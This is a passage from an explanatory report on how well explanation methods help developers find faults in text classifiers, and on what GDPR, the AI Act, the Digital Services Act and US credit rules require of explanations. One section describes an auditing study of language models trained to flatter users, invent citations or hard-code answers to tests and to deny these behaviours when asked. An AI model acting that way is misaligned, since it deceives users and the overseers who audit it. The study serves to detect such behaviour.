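Explanations can help developers confirm and remove faults they already suspect, but they are much less reliable at revealing faults nobody has thought of. This matters because engineers were the main users of explanations in the organisations Bhatt and colleagues studied.

Debugging with explanations has five steps. The developer notices that the model fails on some inputs, inspects explanations of its outputs, guesses the cause, changes the training data or the model, and tests the result. The insurer's engineer might start from complaints about refused water claims. She computes word scores for some of these claims, finds that words from the surveyor's letterhead score highly in several of them, and guesses that the model treats the letterhead as a reason to refuse. She deletes letterheads from the training data, retrains the model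 and checks whether it still refuses valid claims from clients of the surveyor's firm.

Explanations help with the second and third steps. For the other steps, she needs complaints or test results, a way to change the model, and a set of test claims in which the letterhead no longer predicts the outcome.

### Headers in the newsgroup posts

In the best-known example, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in old internet discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly. But LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

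The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to test the classifier on text from another source. They also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

On the web pages, the original classifier did little better than guessing. A developer who tested both versions only on newsgroup posts would have concluded that the cleaning had made the classifier worse. The researchers then showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers, with six words for each of six posts. The workers knew the basics of religion but had no expertise in machine learning, and they were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world.

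In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts, each with its ten highest-scoring words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each person's words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers. Five new people worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the web pages existed. Each chain of three people took just under 11 minutes in total.

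Accuracy improved more when a program picked posts whose explanations together covered many important words than when it picked posts at random. When the program picked the posts, each chain removed about 200 words on average. Three rounds could show at most 300 words, so the workers rejected at least two-thirds of what they saw.

This is good evidence that people can clean up a text classifier once someone has told them it needs cleaning. The workers did not have to notice a failure, and a header word is easy to recognise as irrelevant to religion. The experiment also had no group that worked without explanations. The workers might have done as well with a plain list of the words most closely tied to each label, which would presumably have included "Posting" too.

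### Switching off parts of a network

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tested a different repair on the same newsgroup posts and web pages. Their neural network reduced each text to 30 numbers, or features, each of which responded to certain phrases. They showed ten crowd workers a word cloud of each feature's phrases and asked which label it suggested. If the majority's answer did not match how the network used the feature, the researchers switched the feature off and retrained the network's last layer.

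On average, the workers' answers led to about 14 of the 30 features being switched off. Performance, measured by macro F1, rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages and fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and has a maximum of 1. Many of the phrases the network had linked to atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Gregg.

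The same method reduced gender bias in a network that classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. A measure of the disparity in false positives between women and men fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the corresponding measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

But in a network that detected abusive language, the crowd's choices made gender bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably judged these phrases relevant to abuse, so they left the features on. One person then switched off every feature that involved gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the bias measures, but it also lowered performance by about four points on one dataset and one point on another. The word clouds had described the features well enough, but a single feature could respond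 to both abuse and gender, and the researchers could only keep or remove the whole feature.

A newer model would also need far more than thirty word clouds. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 768 features at the same stage. For larger models, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off attention heads instead. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) did this with large language models. The researchers used actors' names in film reviews as misleading cues, and found heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the problem. However, the researchers had chosen the names themselves, so they knew what to look for.

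### Planting a fault to test the explanation

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested explanation methods on faults they had planted. They copied some of the training texts, inserted made-up words into the copies and labelled each copy according to those words. A model trained on both the original texts and the altered copies scored close to 100% on new texts where only the planted words predicted the label, while a model trained on the original texts alone scored 50%. The first model must therefore have been using the planted words, so a faithful explanation should rank them at the top.

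They planted three kinds of shortcut: a single word, two words that determined the label only when both appeared, and two words whose order determined the label. Real shortcuts can also involve several words. BERT-based sentiment classifiers have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" would mean nothing on its own, and to largely ignore the rest of the review.

The table gives results for BERT on three datasets of film reviews and online comments. A score of 1 means the planted words always ranked at the top.

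| Method | One planted word | Two planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask tokens as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zeros as baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |

Integrated gradients are quick to compute, but with the usual all-zero baseline they often missed even a single planted word. The simplest method, which ignores whether a word counts for or against the label, did best.

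That ranking did not hold for the LSTM, an older type of network. The size of the gradient scored only about 0.5 on the two-word shortcuts in the LSTM, which typically means it found one of the two words. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but scored between 0.29 and 0.59 on the same shortcuts in BERT. The insurer's engineer therefore can't rely on a general recommendation, but she could plant a made-up word in a copy of her training data and see which method finds it.

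Doing well on this test is necessary but not sufficient for debugging. Bastings and colleagues explained only texts that contained the planted words, and a program checked the rankings. A developer has to find such a text herself and realise that the highlighted word should not matter.

### When the developer doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used images to test whether people can do this. They trained models to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then rated whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been warned about possible misleading cues.

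Participants without the warning did not clearly reject the faulty model with any type of explanation. Their median rating was 3 when they saw an explanation and 4 when they saw only the model's predictions, so the explanations may have made them a little more cautious. Among participants with the warning, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that someone has named in advance, so it suits people who already suspect a specific problem.

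The researchers also found that methods for highlighting parts of an image tended to mark the hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it. A highlighted letterhead would therefore not prove the engineer's suspicion.

An earlier image experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues seems more encouraging. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted it. But the ten pictures included two mistakes that pointed to the cue, nearly half the students had already noticed it, and there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without explanations.

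*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Results on images may also not apply to text, where a misleading word can look ordinary.

### Why it is easier to confirm than to discover

A developer who suspects a particular fault can choose which cases to examine. If the engineer suspects the letterhead, she can collect 100 claims that contain it, delete it from each one and count how many recommendations change. Without a suspicion, she can find the fault only if the claims she happens to examine reveal it.

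Suppose the letterhead appears in 2% of claims and she reads the explanations of 20 random ones. The chance that none of them includes it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. She would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The newsgroup workers had a much easier task, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the posts, so ten random posts had a 92% chance of including it at least once.

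Starting from known mistakes greatly improves her chances. If the letterhead appears in 30% of the wrongly refused claims, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten such claims will include it. But she has to know which refusals were wrong, and she still has to recognise the letterhead as a problem. A surveyor's name near the top of a list might seem reasonable in a claim about water damage.

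Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Based on surveys of software developers, *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) suggests that popular explanation tools are less suited to exploring a system for potential faults, and that experienced users may use them to confirm what they already suspect. However, the tools in those surveys were not specifically for debugging.

### Data scientists who explained the fault away

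Developers may see a fault and still accept it. The main evidence comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which used a table of census facts and incomes rather than text. The researchers watched 11 data scientists examine a model with either SHAP or a tool for models that people can read directly. They asked a question about each of six common problems, four of which were in the table itself, such as missing ages filled in with the average.

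Participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Most of the successes came on the two problems that were not flaws in the table. Ten people saw that a model based on 1994 data might not work today, and eight saw that explanations of 20 mistakes were not enough to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were flaws in the table, and the 11 participants spotted them in 11 of 44 possible cases.

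The researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. When they asked about age and income, one participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores on a chart of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all. The researchers had rearranged the labels for about half of the respondents so that the least important facts appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

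Some findings were more hopeful. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The readable models' charts were also easier to understand than SHAP's. But neither part of the study included people who worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped or hurt overall. Participants would have needed more than a chart and a short tutorial to use the tools well.

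### Looking for faults without explanations

A developer can also look for faults by studying the model's mistakes directly. The engineer could group the wrongly refused claims by region, type of damage and surveying firm, and check whether one group stands out. If the model refuses 30% of valid claims from one firm's clients and 5% of those from other firms' clients, she has found a possible source of the fault without computing word scores.

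She could also write a test suite, which works like the compliance officer's diagnostic set. However, *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that tools for this kind of testing need someone to specify the hypothesis in advance. For example, a test that changes the letterhead is easy to write, but she would first have to think of checking the letterhead.

Language models can now suggest hypotheses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked one to propose surface patterns in a set of texts and write each as a short test a computer could run. They kept the patterns that appeared with a particular label much more often than expected by chance. Another language model then edited texts to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and they measured whether the classifier's prediction shifted.

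They tried this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, but BERT relied on only nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by about ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. An engineer who looked only at word counts would therefore suspect some patterns that the models don't rely on. Retraining BERT to depend less on the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy by 12.58 percentage points, to about 65%, on a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words.

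This method covers the whole debugging sequence with hardly any human work, but it can find only patterns that a short program can detect. It would probably miss a model's bias against an angry tone, for example. Ravuru and Srivastava did not compare it with word scores, so it is unclear whether it finds more faults than a patient engineer using LIME would.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

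In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison between explanations and testing for large language models. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent, not a human developer, investigated each model. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behaviour.

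The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts and collect the replies, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model easiest to investigate. On the other types, they made almost no difference or slightly lowered success.

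Some of the failures happened after a tool had produced useful evidence. One model wrote programs that contained the answers to specific tests instead of solving the problem. A tool that reads the model's internal numbers gave a strong clue by pointing to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis.

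Human developers might make better use of such clues, and planted behaviours may differ from faults that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about such experiments. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), which explains failures of a language-model coding agent, 18 of 20 participants praised diagrams of the steps the agent had taken. Those were opinions, and a better test is whether developers then fix the fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes scoring explanation methods this way, but for agents that learn by trial and error, not for text.

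### What to use explanations for

The evidence best supports using explanations to remove clearly irrelevant words and to choose between models that look equally good on the usual tests. Explanations also help developers follow up a suspicion, as long as they confirm it by changing the text and rerunning the model.

To find unknown faults, the insurer's engineer would do better to start with wrongly decided claims and claims from new sources, then use word scores on those claims to get ideas. If she finds nothing odd in 50 explanations, she should not treat that as a reason to release the model. The letterhead may have been absent from all 50 claims, the method may have ranked it too low, or she may have seen it and thought it made sense.

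## What do laws require, and can explanation methods supply it?

Some European and American laws require organisations to give people reasons for decisions about them. Word scores can help an organisation find those reasons, but sending someone a list of scores would not satisfy any of these laws. Other rules require documentation or human oversight instead. The best-known of these rules, in the EU's AI Act, won't apply to systems that assess creditworthiness until December 2027.

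The table shows the law as of December 2026. The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law, and the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and other services that store or carry users' content. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it at work. An insurer that builds and uses its own claims model is both a provider and a deployer.

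| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Status | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation behind an automated decision owes the person information about its logic, on request | Applies | Explanation of how the system reached one result |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation owes the person human review and a chance to object | Applies | Neither explanation nor documentation |
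| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider owes the deployer instructions and output it can interpret | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Documentation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Neither, though explanations may help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer owes the affected person an account of the system's role in a decision | Not postponed, but tied to rules that are | Explanation of one decision |
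| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service owes a user reasons for restricting her content or account | Applies | Explanation of one decision |
| US credit rules | The lender owes a refused applicant its main reasons | Apply | Explanation of one decision |
| US guidance on banks' models | The bank manages the risks of its models under its supervisors' eyes | Replaced in April 2026 | Documentation and testing |

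### A phone contract for €10 a month

The fullest ruling on explanations came from a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated assessment. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

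Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may use such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

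Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The court reasoned that somebody who doesn't know why she was refused can't effectively contest the refusal.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to the woman for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

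The court suggested that, for credit profiles like this one, the Austrian judges could accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, one that tells the woman how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not rule that one is always enough. She must also be able to understand which of her data the company used.

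If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the result the company sent her, the judgment also requires the company to explain that profile. By the same reasoning, explaining a simple model fitted to mimic a complicated one would not be enough if the two reach their answers differently.

Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal either. A company that considers the information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In a case like this, TechCorp's staff, who kept explanations vague to protect their technology, could not decide alone how much to disclose.

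### When a human signs the refusal

Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone, but a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to establish, implement or end a contract. The agency can therefore owe the applicant an explanation even though a lender refused the loan.

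In that case, one company calculated the score and another used it. The ruling doesn't directly settle what happens when a claims handler follows her own employer's model, but a signature alone seems a weak defence. If handlers overrule one recommendation in 200, the insurer would struggle to show that they make the decisions. The insurer therefore has a legal reason to measure overreliance.

### The AI Act's later dates

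The AI Act puts most of its requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Deciding a household water claim is not on the list, so the kitchen claim would probably fall outside these requirements. The insurer would still have to comply with the GDPR.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, overrule it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. It mentions interpretation tools as one aid but doesn't require any particular method.

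These articles were due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems put on the market before the relevant date generally don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly.

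According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output, so it could help someone whose case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a loan officer really made the decision.

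It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use this right yet. Article 113 of the amended Act, which sets the dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so formally Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. The applicant could argue that she already has the right, and the bank could reply that its system is not yet high-risk in law.

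The guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk are also not yet final. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the European Commission published a draft in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue the final version.

### Reasons for removing a post

The Digital Services Act has required all hosting services to provide statements of reasons since February 2024. Under Article 17, a forum that removes a user's post as illegal or against its terms must tell the user what it did and which facts it relied on. It must also name the law or term, explain why the post breaks it, disclose any use of automated means in the decision, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The duty also applies when a service demotes posts or suspends accounts, with an exception for deceptive bulk advertising.

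This is a duty to justify the removal, and the forum can mostly fulfil it without explaining its classifier. Suppose the classifier flagged a post because of the user's name, and a moderator then found that the post threatened someone. The threat would justify removing the post, even though it did not influence the classifier. The engineer would still want to know that the name caused the flag, because the classifier may flag harmless posts by the same user.

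If nobody reviews the post, the forum has to rely on the classifier's output. A highlighted word might help the forum identify the relevant rule, but "idiots: +0.31" doesn't show which rule the post broke or why.

### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders have a more specific duty than European ones. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do so. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's warning that citing internal policy or a failed credit score isn't enough.

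The official interpretation is *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. The lender's reasons must describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a true reason such as "age of automobile" even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

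A lender that combines a scoring system with human judgement has to take its stated reasons from whichever part led to the refusal. If the applicant passed the automated stage and an employee then turned her down, the reasons have to come from the employee's assessment rather than the model's scores.

Two CFPB circulars applied these principles to AI. The first, from 2022, stated that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned lenders against ticking a reason on the agency's sample form if it was not the real reason.

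The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It gave these reasons for all the withdrawn documents together and did not identify a mistake in either circular. It also said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

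The notice did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants accurate reasons. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still directs lenders to add a missing factor to the sample form or explain it under "other". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But lenders now face less pressure from the CFPB, which makes private lawsuits and other regulators more important.

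### What bank supervisors expect

For 15 years, guidance known as SR 11-7 set out how American banks should manage the risk of relying on wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says their practices "appropriately vary" with their risks and their use of models.

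The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which jointly issued the guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI from it because they are new and changing quickly. Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance would therefore cover a bank's text classifier but not a language model that writes refusal letters. Whether it would cover a large language model that outputs only "accept" or "refuse" is less clear.

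This guidance concerns the bank's control of its models and gives applicants no right to reasons. The exclusion doesn't affect Regulation B, so a bank that refuses loans using a language model still has to give accurate reasons for each refusal.

### One refused loan, scored word by word

A loan brings more of these rules into play than the kitchen claim. Suppose a bank's classifier reads the letters in which applicants describe their circumstances, and automatically refuses anyone it scores below 0.50. One applicant writes, "I have been freelance since March, when I moved here," and gets 0.38. The classifier gives 0.62 to a letter with every word masked, and these invented Shapley scores account for the difference:

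| Part of the letter | Score |
|---|---|
| "freelance" | −0.11 |
| "March" | −0.08 |
| "moved" | −0.06 |
| All other words | +0.01 |

Under Regulation B, the bank has to name the factors behind these words. "March" is not a factor, and it could stand for either a short time in freelance work or a short time at her address, which would be different reasons.

To find out which it is, the bank's engineer can edit the letter and run the classifier again. Suppose the score rises to 0.55 when the edited letter has the applicant freelancing for six years but moving in March, and only to 0.40 when it has her living at her address for six years but going freelance in March. Then "length of self-employment" is a well-supported reason. The first edit also gives her the kind of information the CJEU had in mind, because it shows a change that would have led to acceptance.

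The word scores were useful for choosing which edits to try, but could not have been used to predict the results. Adding back the 0.11 for "freelance" gives 0.49, just short of a pass. Shapley scores are averages, so they don't show what one particular change would do.

Another problem is that the main reason a lender gives can depend on whom it compares the applicant with. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons for a scored decision. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of residence and 20 for employment. People who only just passed average 25 and 28, so residence comes first, with a gap of 15 points against 8. All applicants average 22 and 34, so under the second method employment comes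 first, with a gap of 14 points against 12.

Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. The usual software for Shapley scores on text compares the applicant's letter with a masked version of it, not with other applicants' letters, so the bank can't assume that its ranking would qualify. It could check by recomputing the scores against letters from applicants who narrowly passed.

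The next table compares the same list of scores with each duty. For Article 17, the scores are meant to explain a removed post instead of a refused loan.

| Duty | What word scores supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Clues to which parts of her letter counted | The principles in plain words, and any other data the bank used |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Something she could dispute | A person able to reconsider the refusal |
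| AI Act, Article 13 | Help with interpreting an output | Instructions, accuracy figures and known limitations |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Something for an overseer to examine | Time and authority to overrule, and evidence that the scores help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Some elements of the decision | The system's role, and what any human added |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The words that may have led to removal | The rule, why the post broke it, and how to appeal |
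| US credit rules | Candidates for the principal reasons | Named factors, checked against the model |
| US guidance on banks' models | One possible check on the model | Tests on other data, and a record of the model's limits |

The GDPR and the American credit rules both require reasons that reflect what actually happened, so in effect they require explanations to be faithful as well as plainly worded. If the kitchen claim failed because of the surveyor's letterhead, the insurer could not lawfully leave the letterhead out of a GDPR explanation and cite gradual damage instead.

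A bank that uses a large language model could easily break this rule by accident. The model can write a letter that looks just like the required notice but leaves out a factor that changed the decision, as in the experiments with hints. To test the stated reasons, the bank would have to change the application and see whether the decision changes.

### Eight experts on the AI Act

People who work with these rules worry about explanations that only look compliant. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) contacted 50 people in law, policy and AI development, and interviewed eight experts in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. All eight had at least five years' experience, and two specialised in NLP and explainable AI.

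Participants complained mainly that the AI Act is vague. An account executive at a software company objected that it "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Participants also thought that making a model easier to interpret often made it less accurate, and that many organisations lacked people who could use explanation tools properly. The head of an AI training company considered tools like SHAP too technical for most end users.

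Several experts feared that companies would produce explanations to satisfy a rule without helping anyone understand the decision. One expected "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". Another thought companies might choose methods that were easy but ineffective. The experts' remedies included rules for each sector, clearer standards and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision.

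These were predictions, because the requirements for high-risk systems had not begun to apply and still haven't. The study lists only one participant as a legal expert, a university researcher whom it elsewhere calls a government official. The others included a data engineer, two consultants and two research scientists. Their view that the Act is unclear shows how it looks to people who would have to carry it out, but a lawyer might find more guidance in it.

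The interviewers may also have encouraged the complaint. They told participants that explainability is considered essential to meeting the Act's requirements, then asked whether any of the explainability provisions were unclear. Their background note described Article 13 as making outputs explainable to "relevant stakeholders", but the article concerns deployers. Someone who expects the Act to require explanations for every stakeholder will find that it lacks detail.

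Still, other evidence supports the experts' view that guidance is lacking. The European Union postponed the requirements partly because the standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes these standards as a way to turn legal requirements into concrete processes, which is what several participants wanted.

### Would more precise rules be better?

There is a good case for leaving the rules flexible. A rule that prescribed SHAP for everyone would serve a loan applicant badly, and it would become outdated. Rules written in 2018 around word scores for classifiers, for example, would have been little help to a bank whose language model writes whole letters. Most of the experts accepted part of this argument, since they thought explanations should depend on the user and the context.

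European legislators used a similar argument when they dropped plans for a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after release. They wanted to let providers tailor their monitoring to their own organisation, but asked the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

Flexible rules burden the organisations that have to interpret them. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers now have to sort out many questions about AI themselves. A large bank can pay lawyers and run its own tests, but a small lender may copy whatever its software supplier recommends.

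The American credit rules suggest a reasonable compromise. They require a lender's reasons to be specific and true, but are flexible about the method used to find them. They also give examples of acceptable methods, which lenders can compare with their own. European regulators could do the same for text by publishing a few sample refusals, each with an adequate explanation, an inadequate one and the test that distinguishes them.

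### How uncertainty affects the choice of method

Nobody has measured how legal uncertainty affects which methods language teams choose. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci did not ask participants to compare choices made under clear and unclear rules, and compliance was rarely the main motive in the earlier interviews with language practitioners. Still, the rules create some fairly predictable incentives.

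A team that doesn't know what a regulator will accept has reason to choose a familiar method that leaves a record, such as a SHAP chart. If the team only files the chart, it has done what the experts feared. The chart would be useful if the team also turned the scores into reasons and tested them.

A more cautious team may choose a model that people can read directly. A lender using logistic regression can name the factors it scored without relying on a post hoc method that might misdescribe them. But if the simpler model is less accurate, the lender will make more wrong decisions.

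Other teams may add a human reviewer to try to avoid Article 22, but this works only if the reviewer really makes the decision. Or they might keep an old system unchanged to benefit from the AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market. That could delay improvements to the system's explanations if they required significant design changes.

Waiting for the AI Act's standards is risky for any European team that already makes automated decisions about people. The Omnibus left the GDPR's requirements in place, and the court has ruled on what they mean. The bank could start now by writing down the reasons it would give each of 50 refused applicants, then changing each application to see whether those reasons hold.

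## Do explanations make organisations accountable?

Explanations can help people hold an organisation to account, but only if someone has the power to question its decisions and change them. For some purposes, such as checking that a model treats groups equally, measuring its results works better than explaining them. A person who wants to challenge a particular refusal still needs to know the reasons for it.

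*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition applies equally well to an insurer.

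Publishing information does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. The insurer could publish its model's most influential words online without having to answer questions about them. The possibility of consequences matters too, although the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but Bovens notes that they can be very effective at securing redress.

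### What an ombudsman would need

If the claimant takes the refused kitchen claim to an ombudsman, an explanation method can supply some of the information the ombudsman needs, but most of it has to come from elsewhere.

| Part of accountability | What an explanation method can supply | What else the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has to answer | Nothing | A named manager with authority over the model |
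| An account of what happened | Evidence of which words influenced the model | Records of the claim, the model version and the handler's actions |
| A justification | Sometimes a pointer to the relevant facts | The policy clause, and evidence that it applies |
| Questions | Something specific to ask about | A complaints procedure, and staff who can rerun the model |
| Judgement | Some of the evidence | A reviewer who did not make the decision |
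| Consequences | Nothing | Power to pay the claim, compensate the claimant or withdraw the model |

The complaint may arrive six months after the refusal. If the engineer has retrained the model by then, new word scores will describe a different model from the one used in the refusal. The insurer therefore has to keep the old model, the exact text it processed, and a record of what the handler saw and whether she considered accepting the claim.

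The ombudsman has to decide whether the refusal was right and whether the insurer reached it properly. If the leak did last for months, the refusal may be right even though the surveyor's letterhead caused it. But the letterhead matters to the surveying firm's other clients, whose leaks may have been sudden. If the insurer gave only the justification, those clients would not learn that the letterhead caused the refusal.

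Savulescu, Babic and Cohen similarly distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that justifies the act. They argue that post hoc methods are supposed to give the first kind of reason but give at most the second. This argument seems too sweeping for text classifiers, since some post hoc methods reliably found the words that Bastings and colleagues had planted. It better describes a letter in which a language model explains its own refusal.

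Neither kind of reason establishes who is to blame. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that current approaches to explainable AI often cannot support judgements such as blame. In the letterhead case, word scores might help to prove that the model was faulty, but not that anyone was careless. If the engineer had warned about letterheads and a manager released the model anyway, the evidence would be in their emails and test reports. The insurer should also decide in advance who is responsible for the model, or the handler may take the blame for a fault she had no way to find.

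### Is the model fair?

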